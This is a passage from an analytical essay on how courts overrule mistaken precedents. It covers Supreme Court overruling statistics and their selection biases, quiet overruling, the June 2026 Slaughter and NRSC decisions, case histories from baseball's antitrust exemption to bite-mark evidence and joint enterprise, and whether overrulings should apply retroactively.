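| Terms | Cases decided | Cases that overruled an earlier decision | Share of cases | Per 1,000 earlier cases |
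|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1904 | 4,901 | 6 | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| 1965–1984 | 3,269 | 69 | 2.1% | 3.1 |
| 2005–2024 | 1,471 | 21 | 1.4% | 0.8 |

None of these shares measures how likely courts are to correct a wrong precedent. Pew divides by the number of new cases, most of which don't put an old ruling in question. We would instead need to know how many wrong precedents were standing, and nobody has counted them. Lawyers disagree about which precedents are wrong, and some mistakes have not come to light yet. 21 overrulings could have removed 42% of the seriously mistaken rulings standing in 2005 if there were 50 of them, but only about 1% if there were 2,000. Some overrulings may also have replaced a good rule with a bad one.

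As a share of new cases, overruling was about twelve times as common in 2005–2024 as in 1885–1904, but relative to the stock of earlier cases, it was about equally common in both periods. Neither denominator is a count of wrong precedents, but the comparison shows that the rise since the nineteenth century partly reflects the larger number of cases available to overrule.

People often use these figures to argue about whether the current Court respects precedent. SCOTUSblog quotes Justice Barrett's remark that the Court has overturned precedent about once a year under Chief Justice John Roberts, compared with two and a half or three times a year under his two predecessors. It also quotes the law professor Jonathan Adler, who makes a similar point but admits that the Court now hears fewer cases. If the Court had heard as many cases in 2005–2024 as in 1965–1984 and still overruled at its actual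 rate of 1.4%, there would have been about 47 overrulings. That is still fewer than 69, but it closes about half the gap. This adjustment is doubtful, though, because the justices choose their cases and would probably take any in which they wanted to overrule a precedent.

Any list of overruled decisions is open to dispute. GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), from an edition of the official Constitution Annotated commentary, warns that readers must sometimes deduce an overruling from related cases. Pew's data come from the Library of Congress, which counts a decision as overruled only if a majority of the Court said so or used "functionally equivalent" language. The totals are still fairly consistent. An older study, *"Overruling" Opinions in the Supreme Court*, found at least ninety overruling cases up to the 1956 term, and Pew's data show 72 up to 1944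 and 102 up to 1964.

### How long overruled decisions had lasted

The decisions that the Court overruled had stood for about 29 years on average. Pew Research Center found that 167 of them (57%) had lasted less than 25 years, including 71 that had lasted ten years or less. Another 78 (27%) had lasted 25 to 49 years. The other 47 had lasted at least 50 years, and ten of those had lasted at least a century.

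The figure of about 29 years comes from a list of overruled decisions, which leaves out every ruling that is still standing, so it can't show how long a mistaken ruling typically lasts. Suppose a court issues 100 rulings in one year, and each has a 1% chance of being overruled in every later year. After 50 years, the court has overruled about 39 of them, and those lasted 23 years on average. But the average lifespan of all 100 will be 100 years. Now suppose the yearly chance is only 0.1%. After 50 years, the court has overruled about five, which lasted 25 years on average, while the average lifespan of all 100 will be 1,000 years. The average for overruled rulings is almost the same in both cases, even though rulings last ten times as long in the second.

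This problem is extreme in the real list, which contains 292 overruled decisions, about 1% of everything the Court has decided. Most of the other 99% are presumably right, or too minor for anyone to challenge, but some are mistakes that the Court may never correct.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. In the 2005–2024 terms, the average overruled decision had lasted about 38 years, compared with 29 over the Court's whole history. The average would probably have risen even if the Court's habits had never changed, because in 1810 it had no decisions more than 19 years old to overrule, and now it has two centuries of them. The increase therefore may not mean that the Court has become slower to correct itself.

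### What makes overruling more likely

A better method is to follow every ruling, including those that survive, from the day the court issues it and see what raises or lowers its yearly chance of being overruled. The political scientists James Spriggs and Thomas Hansford did this in 2001 for Supreme Court decisions from the 1946 to 1995 terms. They found that the Court was more likely to overrule a precedent when the current justices were ideologically further from it, and when earlier decisions had treated it negatively, such as by limiting or criticizing it. The Court was less likely to overrule a precedent that interpreted a statute. The political climate outside the Court made no clear difference.

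Because of ideology, some overrulings follow a change of judges rather than the discovery of a mistake. In the model of strict and lenient judges, overrulings of this kind do not improve the law on average. Schultz and Bourgault (2025) report that, under Roberts, justices appointed by Republican presidents have voted to reject constitutional precedents far more often than those appointed by Democrats, which they attribute to a lack of respect for precedent. However, a conservative majority chooses which cases to hear and has more reason to reopen liberal precedents, so the liberal justices have had fewer chances to vote against a precedent they dislike. The figures can't show how the liberal justices would vote if they had a majority.

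Brandeis recommended this protection for statutory precedents in *Burnet*, and Pew's breakdown by subject loosely fits it. Criminal procedure, where many disputes are constitutional, makes up 11% of the Court's cases but 27% of those that overruled a precedent. Federal taxation, which is mostly statutory, makes up 5% of all cases and 2.5% of the overruling ones.

More recent evidence is less clear. *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent* (Epstein, Landes and Liptak, 2015) found only inconclusive support for the claim that the Roberts Court departs from constitutional precedents more readily than from others. Criticism of a precedent by lower courts and lawyers was a stronger and more consistent predictor of departures. This suggests that the justices respond to such criticism, which is encouraging if the critics are usually right. But lawyers may also criticize a precedent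 most when they can see that the Court is already inclined to drop it.

These tendencies don't allow anyone to predict a particular case with much confidence. The Congressional Research Service surveyed the Court's decisions and concluded that it is difficult to predict when the Court will overrule a precedent, partly because the justices have never given a complete list of the factors they use or said how they weigh them.

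### How precedents fade

A ruling can also lose its influence gradually without being overruled. In 1976 Landes and Richard Posner compared a body of precedent to capital, such as a factory's machines. Judges and lawyers get useful information from it, each new ruling adds to it, and it depreciates as society and the law change and old rulings fit new disputes less well. If a precedent loses 5% of its value each year, it will be worth half as much after about 14 years and about a third as much after 20. At that rate, the stock of a court that adds 100 rulings a year will level off at the value of 2,000 new ones. In a field that changes so fast that precedents lose value at twice that rate, it will level off at 1,000.

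Landes and Posner used the ages of the decisions that judges cite to estimate how quickly precedents lose value, and found that Supreme Court precedents lost it more slowly than those of the appeals courts. In 2013 Spriggs and Ryan Black found that citations to a Supreme Court decision fall steeply as it gets older. If citations measure influence, most early mistakes should fade even if no court overrules them.

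But a ruling can stay influential after lawyers stop citing it. They may stop because nobody disputes it, or because they cite a newer decision that repeats it. In the storage example, an adjudicator who lets an agent clear out a folder of saved memories will probably cite last month's ruling about folders rather than the original one about a single file. After a few years nobody cites the original, but adjudicators still decide every case on the idea that a memory is "only a file". Citation decay is therefore weak evidence that an early mistake has stopped doing harm, particularly if the newer rulings are dependent rulings.

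### Quiet overruling

Courts can also deliberately weaken a precedent without overruling it. In WNIN's interview *How the Supreme Court has quietly overturned precedent* (2026), the lawyer and political scientist Adam Feldman gives the example of *Lemon v. Kurtzman*, a 1971 decision that restricted public funding of religious schools. He says the Court never explicitly overruled it but kept narrowing it until it no longer applied to any situation. Feldman thinks the justices often prefer this approach because constant overruling would damage the Court's legitimacy and leave lower courts and the public unsure what the law is.

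*Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* gives the example of *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required courts to defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had stopped relying on *Chevron* well before overruling it in 2024, when it described what remained as a "decaying husk with bold pretensions". A list of overruled decisions would therefore show *Chevron* as lasting 40 years, although the Court relied on it for less time than that.

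Justices sometimes disagree about whether they have overruled a precedent. Wake Up To Politics' *How Often Does the Supreme Court Overturn Precedent?* (2026) describes *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case about voting districts and race. Alito, writing for the majority, said the Court was only updating the framework it had set out in a 1986 decision. Kagan, in dissent, said the majority had transformed it "under the guise" of an update. If she is right, the official counts miss at least one important reversal. But earlier Courts also overruled precedents without saying so, so the counts don't necessarily understate the current Court's reversals relative to theirs.

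When a court quietly overrules a bad precedent, lower courts may still have to follow it, which is a serious drawback for people the precedent harms. *Disfavored Precedent as a Challenge for the Lower Federal Courts* (2026) discusses what those courts should do when the Supreme Court gradually weakens a decision or begins to ignore it. Feldman says they have a fair amount of discretion, and that some use it to limit the precedent further while others look for ways around the limits. People with the same claim may then get different results in different parts of the country.

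### Two overrulings in June 2026

When Pew published its count, the Court was considering whether to overrule two more precedents. It overruled both on consecutive days at the end of June 2026. The same six justices formed both majorities, and the Court had already weakened both precedents.

The older one was *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which let Congress bar the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a business regulator, without good cause. The Court reasoned that the FTC did not exercise executive power, because its work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. In March 2025 President Trump fired two commissioners without claiming good cause, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

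Roberts's majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) recounts how later decisions had undermined the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor*. In 1976 and 1983 the Supreme Court held that suing lawbreakers and writing detailed regulations are executive work. In 1988 it accepted that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend *Humphrey's* to new situations. Roberts concluded, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

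Roberts's history is open to dispute. He says the Court applied *Humphrey's* only once, in 1958, but notes that the dissent reads the 1988 decision as applying and expanding it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that courts at first applied the precedent broadly to agencies run by boards. So it isn't obvious when *Humphrey's* stopped having effect. It formally lasted 91 years, but on Roberts's account its reasoning had failed by 1988, after 53. KEYT reported that in 2025 the Court let the firing of two senior labor officials stand despite the precedent. A trial judge still ruled for Slaughter that year because of *Humphrey's*, though the Supreme Court put the order on hold.

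The other precedent, *Colorado II*, was 25 years old. In that 2001 case, the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, federal limits on how much a political party can spend on campaigning in coordination with its candidates. The limits were meant to stop donors from getting around the cap on gifts to a candidate by giving to the party instead. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared *Colorado II* to a stool that had lost all three of its legs. Later cases had required a closer fit between a spending limit and its purpose, rejected one of the purposes the Court relied on in 2001, and found that other laws could deal with donors who tried to evade the cap.

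The appeals court had upheld the limits because *Colorado II* bound it, but a majority of its judges questioned the precedent in their opinions. Epstein and colleagues found that this sort of criticism predicts overruling. The case also shows that lower-court judges can help correct a precedent while following it, by saying what they think is wrong with it. A language model that always applies the rulings it is given could do the same.

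Both majorities treated conflict with later cases as a reason to overrule. The Court had decided those later cases itself, so it can help create the conflict it later relies on. This affects how to read Spriggs and Hansford's finding about negative treatment, because limiting a precedent may be an early stage of overruling it and not a separate cause. The same sequence of decisions could come from a court sensibly correcting a mistake, as each new case tests the old reasoning again, or from a majority reaching a result it wanted from the start without ever appearing to take a large step.

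Reliance did little to save either precedent, although Congress had designed agencies around *Humphrey's* for decades. Roberts held that Congress has no legitimate interest in keeping power that the Constitution gives to the president, and Kavanaugh gave no weight to outside campaign groups that had benefited from the limits on parties. In the formula for when overruling is worthwhile, this leaves some people's losses out of T. Long reliance entrenches a ruling only if later judges think people were entitled to rely on it.

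### Following one rule for 35 years

Counts of overrulings can't show whether the law as a whole is moving toward better rules, because so much of it changes in other ways. Anthony Niblett, Richard Posner and Andrei Shleifer tested that question more directly in 2010. Two of them had a stake in the answer, since Posner had argued that the common law tends toward efficiency and Shleifer had helped prove the Cardozo theorem.

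Niblett and his colleagues studied the economic loss rule, under which someone who suffers only a financial loss, with no injury or damage to other property, generally can't sue for negligence and has to rely on a contract. For example, under the rule, a builder who loses $200,000 because an architect's faulty plans delay a building can't sue the architect for negligence if his only contract is with the owner. Courts have made various exceptions. The researchers collected 461 decisions by state appeals courts in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005 and traced whether the courts applied the rule or allowed an exception.

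The law did not settle over the 35 years, and it developed differently in different states. The outcomes depended partly on what plaintiffs claimed, on the relative economic power of the two sides, and on federal decisions that did not bind the state courts. The influence of economic power is a particular problem for the optimistic view, and it fits Rubin's warning that the law may come to favor whoever can invest more in litigation.

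Courts should be relatively likely to converge in construction disputes, because these are commercial, both sides often have lawyers and money, and few judges have strong political feelings about them. If the law doesn't settle there, it is hard to be confident that it does in more divisive areas.

The study still can't rule out slow improvement. The decisions averaged only about nine per state over 35 years, which gave courts few chances to correct anything. Rubin's mechanism can take decades to work where courts rarely change rules, and it never removes every bad one, so it predicts some variation between states. States may also have had good reasons to differ, such as different kinds of contract in their construction industries. The economic loss rule is also only one rule in one industry. A similar study of product liability, where the courts moved in one direction for over a century,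 might well have found a steady trend.

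## Five early rulings and what became of them

The histories of five rulings help explain why one mistaken ruling lasts three years and another more than a century, which statistics on overruling don't explain. The selection is biased because it includes only rulings whose errors are now known, and leaves out early rulings that turned out well and mistakes that nobody has noticed. It can therefore show how mistakes spread and end, but not how often they do.

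### Baseball's exemption from antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, covers trade between states but not purely local business. A Baltimore baseball club sued the major leagues under the act for destroying the rival league it belonged to. The club won $80,000, which the trial court tripled, but an appeals court threw the judgment out. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the appeals court's decision in *Federal Baseball Club v. National League* (1922). Justice Holmes reasoned that a game is a local event even though the teams cross state lines to play it, just as a law firm does not engage in interstate commerce by sending a lawyer to argue a case in another state.

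The ruling may have been reasonable in 1922, when courts read "commerce" narrowly and radio stations had only just begun to broadcast games. By the 1950s, teams were selling broadcasts across the country, and the Court was defining interstate commerce far more broadly. George Toolson, a minor-league player who had been barred from baseball for refusing a transfer, asked the Court to reconsider the ruling.

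In *Toolson v. New York Yankees, Inc.* (1953), the US Supreme Court refused in a single paragraph to overturn its 1922 ruling on baseball. It pointed out that Congress had left the ruling alone and that baseball had developed for thirty years in reliance on it. The Court also restated the 1922 ruling as deciding that "Congress had no intention of including the business of baseball" in the antitrust laws. Holmes, who wrote the 1922 opinion, had not discussed whether Congress wanted to exempt baseball in particular. His reason no longer worked, so the Court kept his result and gave a new reason for it.

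The Court then declined to give boxing, theater or football the same exemption. In the football case, in 1957, it admitted that it would have no doubt that antitrust law covered baseball too if the question were new. When the St. Louis Cardinals traded the outfielder Curt Flood to Philadelphia without his consent, he also sued, and lost by five votes to three in *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972). The majority accepted that baseball was interstate commerce and called the exemption an anomaly, but said that Congress, not the Court, should end it. Justice William Douglas, who had joined the majority in *Toolson*, wrote in dissent that he had lived to regret that vote.

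The players eventually got most of what they wanted without the courts. In 1975 an arbitrator ruled that a club could not renew a player's contract forever, and the players' union used that ruling in negotiations. Congress acted only in 1998, when the Curt Flood Act gave major-league players the same antitrust rights as other professional athletes. The exemption still covers the business of baseball "other than MLB player employment", according to a court filing quoted by Front Office Sports.

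People are still trying to end baseball's antitrust exemption. Minor-league clubs that had lost their ties to major-league teams asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, with support from 18 state attorneys general, but the parties settled in 2023. Deubert (2025) reports in *Decision in Cangrejeros Means Baseball's Antitrust Exemption Nears Possible Supreme Court Review* that a federal appeals court applied the exemption to a league in Puerto Rico in July 2025, while acknowledging that the Supreme Court had called it "unrealistic" and "aberrational". In a brief, Senator Mike Lee (2025) urged the justices to overrule the 1922 decision and argued, as Alito had in *Kimble*, that silence from Congress is not approval. The Court declined to take the case on March 2, 2026, according to Mealey's *Supreme Court Denies Puerto Rico Baseball Franchisee's Antitrust Law Petition* (2026). It had turned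 away a case about minor-league pay five months earlier.

A court has now extended a 103-year-old Supreme Court ruling that hardly anyone defends on its original grounds. The 2023 settlement also fits Rubin's expectation that judge-made law will favor monopolies, since Major League Baseball can afford to settle a case that looks dangerous.

### Wiretapping

During Prohibition, federal agents spent months listening to the telephone calls of Roy Olmstead, who ran a large liquor-smuggling business in Seattle. They tapped the lines in the basement of his office building and along the streets near the smugglers' houses, without entering anyone's home or office. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was neither a search nor a seizure under the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts both. The majority reasoned that the agents had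 not trespassed and had only listened, without taking any physical thing.

The majority did not foresee how much of private life would move onto the telephone, or how good listening devices would become. But Brandeis anticipated more powerful surveillance, warning in dissent that the government might one day be able to reproduce private papers in court without taking them out of the drawer.

Later courts built on the idea that only a physical intrusion counts as a search. In 1942 the Supreme Court allowed agents to hold a listening device against the wall of a suspect's office, because they were in the room next door. In 1961 it excluded conversations picked up by a microphone on a spike, because the spike had gone through a shared wall and touched a heating duct. A suspect's privacy could therefore depend on whether a device went a few inches into a wall. This distinction resembles the strained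 ones that English judges drew before 1966.

A statute probably helped *Olmstead* survive. Congress restricted the interception of calls in 1934, and three years later the Court read that law as keeping wiretap evidence out of federal trials. Many of the defendants with the best reason to attack *Olmstead* could now rely on the statute instead. It did not protect people whose conversations the police picked up with a hidden microphone.

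The Court abandoned the trespass rule in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had put a microphone on the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles that Charles Katz used for illegal betting. The Court held, seven to one, that this was a search and that the agents had needed a warrant. It said that its later decisions had already eroded the basis of the trespass rule, the same argument that Roberts and Kavanaugh made in their June 2026 opinions. All the justices of 1928 had left the Court by then. The police could also adapt easily, since they could still listen in with a judge's prior permission, and Congress set up a procedure for that in 1968.

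### Joint enterprise in English murder law

*Chan Wing-Siu* (decided in 1984, reported in 1985) concerned men who took knives to a robbery in a Hong Kong flat, where a man was stabbed to death. The Privy Council ruled that when people commit a crime together and one of them goes on to commit another, a companion is also guilty of the second crime if he foresaw that it might happen and carried on anyway. Under this rule, a burglar who realized that his partner might stab the householder could be guilty of murder even if he never wanted anyone to get hurt.

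The judges overlooked a good deal of law. According to the UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016), they mentioned only two English cases. They left out, for example, an 1831 case in which two men went out to steal apples and one attacked a watchman with a bludgeon. The trial judge told the jury to convict the other man of the attack only if the two had shared a purpose of using extreme violence to avoid capture. The Privy Council also gave the policy argument only two sentences, and seemed to assume that the companion would otherwise go free, when he would usually have been guilty of manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence.

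English courts followed the decision although it did not bind them, and so did Australia's highest court in 1995. Two years later the House of Lords approved the rule, which made it binding in England. Lord Mustill would have preferred a lesser form of guilt for someone who foresaw a killing but had not agreed to it, but he went along with his four colleagues for the sake of clarity. He revealed his doubts, as Talley hopes judges will, but the rule still lasted another 19 years.

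Ameen Jogee had shouted encouragement outside a house in Leicester while his friend stabbed a man inside. His lawyers, together with those for a Jamaican prisoner and two campaigning groups, gave the Supreme Court a much fuller review of the old cases than any earlier court had received. The Court unanimously held that foresight is only evidence of intention and can't replace it. It also found that the rule caused trouble for trial judges, produced large numbers of appeals, and oddly required a less guilty mind from the helper than from the killer. The prosecution argued that, after so long, Parliament should make any change. The Court replied that judges had widened this part of the common law and could correct it themselves.

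Some dispute that the old rule was a mistake. *The Demise of "Parasitic Accessorial Liability"* (2016) examines a wider selection of cases, going back to 1553, and concludes that the Court was reforming the law rather than tidying it up. The highest courts of Australia and Hong Kong considered *Jogee* and kept the old rule. *Jogee* therefore better illustrates how a court can reverse itself after three decades than how it recovers from a clear error.

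The correction has done little for people convicted earlier. The legal magazine *Counsel* reported an estimate that almost 500 people were convicted of murder as secondary parties between 2005 and 2013. But the Supreme Court said its ruling did not invalidate old convictions, and anyone appealing late would have to show "substantial injustice". The magazine The Justice Gap reports that 99 people cited *Jogee* within a year in applications to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which can send old cases back to the Court of Appeal.

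In 2018, John Crilly became the first person to win a late appeal. He and another man had broken into the home of a 71-year-old, whom the other man killed with a single punch, according to The Justice Gap's *John Crilly*. The Law Commission's *Criminal Appeals* (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal had allowed only two such appeals by February 2025.

Two is very few, but nobody knows what the right number would be. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, points out that prosecutors rarely relied on foresight alone. Juries don't give reasons, so it is seldom clear whether they thought a defendant intended the violence or merely foresaw it. Some of the 500 would also have been convicted of murder under the correct rule. The uncertainty counts against the prisoner because he has to show injustice. According to *Autism and the criminal law* (Gerry, 2026), Alex Henry,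 convicted in 2014, was still in prison in December 2026. Gerry, who represented Jogee and has also acted for Henry, says Henry threw a punch and learned only later that a friend had used a knife.

### Bite marks

In 1974, an elderly woman in California was found strangled, with a wound on her nose that looked like a bite. Investigators had her body exhumed about seven weeks after her death and took casts of the wound. Three dentists testified that the teeth of Walter Marx, who lodged with her at weekends, had made it.

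In *People v. Marx* (1975), the California Court of Appeal conceded that there was "no established science of identifying persons from bite marks". It allowed the evidence anyway, because the trial judge could look at the casts and photographs and judge the match for himself. One of the dentists also called the bite among the deepest and most distinct ever recorded in human skin. Even so, the trial judge, who sat without a jury, said he might have had a reasonable doubt if the bite had been the only evidence.

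Later courts used *Marx* to admit bite-mark evidence generally, though they could easily have confined it to unusually deep bites or to cases with plenty of other evidence. An Illinois appeals court followed it the next year, although three dentists had testified for the defense that the accused man's teeth did not match. CSIDDS's *Bitemark Case Law* (2014), a list by a critic of the technique, quotes 25 appeal decisions, beginning with *Marx*, that rejected challenges to such evidence. By 1989 a Michigan court had said that scientists generally accepted the technique.

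This required no new science. As in a cascade, each court could cite the courts before it, and the accumulating decisions looked like evidence that the method worked. The episode also supports Schauer's worry about first cases, because courts used a ruling on the most striking bite on record as a model for cases involving ordinary bruises.

A 2009 National Academy of Sciences report found that techniques such as bite-mark matching "lack any actual scientific underpinning", as The Intercept put it in 2015. One problem, according to the Death Penalty Information Center, is that skin stretches and can distort a mark during the bite and afterwards. Open Casebook's *The Persistent Past* describes how Mary Bush and her colleagues pressed dental molds into the skin of human cadavers, where earlier researchers had used animal skin, and found that the same teeth could leave noticeably different marks.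 The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, reviewed the research in 2022 and also found no adequate scientific foundation for the method.

The courts have been slow to respond. Morgan (2024) wrote in *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again* that *Marx* was still a precedent and that no American court had ruled bite marks inadmissible. One reason is that a scientific report does not overrule a precedent. Somebody has to bring a case, and the person with the most reason to do so is often a prisoner whose appeals have run out.

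The case of William Richards, who was convicted of murdering his wife in California, shows how hard that can be. The dentist who had testified against him withdrew his opinion, and DNA from the crime scene pointed to an unknown man. A judge ruled that the conviction should be overturned, but in 2012 the state's supreme court disagreed, ruling 4–3 that the dentist's original opinion did not count as false evidence. The legislature changed the definition of false evidence in 2014, and the court overturned the conviction in 2016.

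Texas had passed a more general law in 2013. It lets a court overturn a conviction if scientific evidence that was not available at the trial would probably have led to a different verdict, including when the science has since changed. The law helped Steven Chaney, whom a jury had convicted of murder in 1987 after a dentist put the odds that someone else had made a bite mark at one in a million. The state's highest criminal court declared him innocent in 2018. In October 2025 the same court used the law to halt the execution of Robert Roberson, whom prosecutors had accused of shaking his young daughter to death, and told a trial court to reexamine the medical evidence.

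Such a law can undo a conviction, but it leaves the precedent in force. Chaney went free without any court having to overrule the decisions that had let the dentist testify.

### The compulsory flag salute

In 1935 a school district in Minersville, Pennsylvania, expelled two children, Lillian and William Gobitas, for refusing to salute the American flag. They were Jehovah's Witnesses and believed the salute was a form of idol worship. The Supreme Court upheld the expulsions by eight votes to one in *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940), whose title misspells the family's name. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that national unity was a legitimate aim and that judges should not second-guess school boards about how to promote it.

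In the weeks after the ruling, mobs attacked Witnesses in many parts of the country and burned one of their meeting halls in Maine. France was falling to Germany at the time, so fear of disloyalty would probably have caused some of this violence anyway. The ruling's effect on schools is clearer. In January 1942, West Virginia's board of education made the salute compulsory in a resolution that borrowed much of its language from Frankfurter's opinion.

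That June, three of the justices who had voted with Frankfurter said in a dissent in another case about Jehovah's Witnesses that they now thought *Gobitis* was wrong. A federal court in West Virginia then refused to follow the precedent, pointing out that four sitting justices had publicly rejected it. The Law Lords in *Spectrum Plus* would have disapproved of this. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court and overruled *Gobitis* by six votes to three.

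Two of the six were new justices, and three others had changed their minds. The votes suggest that the Court's change of position required both. The Witnesses would have lost six to three if nobody had changed his mind, and five to four if the two departing justices had stayed and voted as before.

### Comparing the ways out

| Ruling | Did the error become visible? | Who could challenge it? | What had been built on it? | Had the judges changed? |
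|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (1922, still partly in force) | Yes, by the 1950s | Players and clubs, some of whom settled | An industry's contracts and structure | All of them, by 1953 |
| Wiretapping (1928–1967) | Yes, and a dissent predicted it | Criminal defendants | Police methods that could continue with a warrant | All of them |
| Joint enterprise (1984–2016) | Slowly, and some still dispute it | Convicted people, with help from campaigners | Hundreds of murder convictions | All of them |
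| Bite marks (1975, still a precedent) | Yes, clearly by 2009 | Defendants and prisoners, case by case | Convictions in many states | Many, but across separate courts |
| Flag salute (1940–1943) | Yes, within weeks | An organized religious group | School rules only a few years old | Two of nine |

An error can be obvious for decades without anyone correcting it. The Supreme Court practically admitted its mistake about baseball in 1957, and the scientific case against bite-mark evidence has been strong since 2009. Replacing the judges is not enough either. None of the justices from 1922 was still on the Court when Toolson lost, but the justices who decided his case thought Congress should make the change. The judges in *Jogee* heard much the same argument and rejected it, which suggests that a court's view of who should correct a mistake can matter as much as its view of the mistake.

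The disruption caused by changing course seems to explain more. In the formula for when overruling is worthwhile, the flag salute ruling had a low T, because schools only had to stop expelling children, and a high S, because the children were losing their education. The police could also adapt to *Katz* fairly easily. Overruling *Chan Wing-Siu* could have been very disruptive if it had reopened every murder conviction that depended on that ruling. The Court kept T down by leaving those convictions in place, so much of the burden of correcting the old rule fell on the people it had harmed most. Five cases that differ in so many ways can't prove that disruption was decisive, but it very likely mattered.

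The challengers differed in what they wanted as well as in what they could afford. A minor-league club that receives a good settlement has little reason to keep litigating. The Witnesses needed a ruling that would protect all their children, so a private deal with one school district would not have been enough. A prisoner convicted on bite-mark evidence mainly needs to get out, and if a court frees him because of new DNA evidence, he has no reason to insist that it also reject the dentist's method.

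Partial remedies had a similar effect. Arbitration freed major-league players, the 1934 statute protected many people whose telephones the government had tapped, and the Texas law can free some people convicted on bad science. Each remedy helped some of the people with the strongest reason to attack the underlying precedent, which left fewer of them to do so. Major-league players now have their antitrust rights, but in 2025 minor-league players who complain of poverty wages were still asking the Supreme Court to reconsider the 1922 ruling.

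## Whether an overruling should reach back in time

Any court that overrules a precedent has to decide what happens to people who made deals, paid taxes or went to prison under the old rule. When the UK Supreme Court corrected the law of murder in *Jogee*, it left the old convictions standing.

Suppose a court decides in 2010 that landlords may keep the interest on tenants' deposits. In 2020 a tenant persuades the court that the decision was wrong. The court has four main options, and the table shows who gets the new rule under each.

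| New rule applies to | The tenant who won | Tenants already suing | Tenants who lost interest but have not sued | Tenants whose cases ended before 2020 | Later tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Future events only | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Future events and the present parties | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Future events and all open cases | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

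The US Supreme Court has used or approved all four. In 1963 it gave poor defendants a right to a free lawyer in serious criminal cases, and even prisoners whose appeals had ended could rely on the new rule. In 1932 it allowed Montana's courts to change a rule for future events only. Charles Katz benefited from the wiretapping decision that bears his name, but in *Desist v. United States* (1969) the Court limited that decision, for everyone else, to surveillance conducted after it. Since 1987 the Court has applied new rules of criminal procedure to every case that is still open.

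### The American experiment

Cardozo (1932) explained in *Great Northern Ry. Co. v. Sunburst Oil Refining Co* that the Montana case began after an oil company paid a railway the freight rate that a state commission had approved. The rate assumed that the company's product weighed 7.4 pounds a gallon, but it weighed 6.6 at most, so the company had paid for about 12% more weight than it shipped. Under a 1921 ruling by Montana's highest court, shippers could recover such overcharges. On the railway's appeal, the same court decided that the 1921 ruling was wrong but said it would drop the rule only for future shipments, so the railway still had to repay the oil company.

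The railway argued that this violated the US Constitution. Cardozo, who had recently joined the Supreme Court, replied that the Constitution "has no voice upon the subject". He wrote that a state's courts could treat an overruled decision as good law for events before the overruling, or follow the declaratory theory and treat it as never having been law, but he did not say which was wiser.

The Court began limiting its own decisions in this way in the 1960s, when it was rapidly expanding the rights of people accused of crimes. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) it barred state courts from using evidence that the police had found in illegal searches. A Louisiana court had convicted Linkletter of burglary in 1959, after police took his keys and searched his home and business without a warrant. His appeals had ended by the time the Court decided *Mapp*. He pointed out that the search of his home came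 after the search of Mapp's, yet only she went free.

The US Supreme Court rejected Linkletter's claim in *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965). It considered the purpose of the new rule, how far people had relied on the old one, and how reopening old cases would affect the courts. The purpose of *Mapp* was to deter illegal police searches, and releasing Linkletter could not deter a search that had already happened. New hearings would also have to deal with lost evidence and faded memories. The Court had applied some other new rules to old convictions, such as the right to a lawyer, but it distinguished them from *Mapp* because they make verdicts more reliable.

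In *Chevron Oil Co v Huson* (1971), the Court adopted a similar test for civil cases. (This is not the 1984 *Chevron* decision about federal agencies.) Huson was injured on an oil rig off Louisiana and sued about two years later. While his case was pending, the Court decided in another case that state law governed such claims, and Louisiana's time limit was one year. The Court did not apply that decision to Huson. It considered whether the decision had made new law, whether applying it to past events would help or hinder its purpose, and how much unfairness would result. Huson had an unusually good claim to protection because it was too late for him to meet the one-year limit.

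### Harlan's objection

Justice John Marshall Harlan supported prospective rulings at first. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mackey v. United States* (1971), he admitted that he had seen them as a way to limit decisions he thought unsound. Other justices liked them because they made overdue reforms feasible. The results became hard to defend. When the Court required police to warn suspects of their rights in *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), it reversed the convictions of the defendants in that group of cases but otherwise applied the rule only to trials that began later. Dissenting in *Desist v. United States* (1969), Harlan concluded that the whole subject "must be rethought".

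He argued mainly that a court may announce a new rule only because it must decide a case according to law. If it then decides the next case by a rule it no longer believes in, it is choosing when a law should take effect, which is a legislature's job. He compared the practice to "fishing one case from the stream of appellate review" and letting similar cases flow by. He also thought it unfair that two defendants with the same complaint, at the same stage of their appeals, would get different results only because the Court happened to pick one of their cases.

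The U.S. Supreme Court accepted both arguments in *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987), which shows how arbitrary that choice could be. James Batson and Randall Griffith, both Black, went on trial in the same Kentucky court about three months apart, and the same prosecutor removed Black people from both juries. Batson's case reached the Supreme Court first. In 1986, while Griffith's petition was waiting, the Court ruled for Batson and made such removals much easier to challenge. In *Griffith*, the Court held that the new rule also applied to Griffith and everyone else whose conviction was not yet final. It made no exception for new rules that broke sharply with the past.

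Justice Byron White objected in dissent that applying a new rule to open cases but not final ones only moved the unfairness. Two people could commit the same crime on the same day and get different rules because one court worked faster. Limiting a new rule to defendants whose last names begin with S would also save resources, he wrote, but nobody would accept that. White was right that luck affects when a case becomes final. But a judge with an open case has to decide it by some rule, and it is odd to use one she now thinks is wrong. A final case has already been decided, so reopening it needs a further justification.

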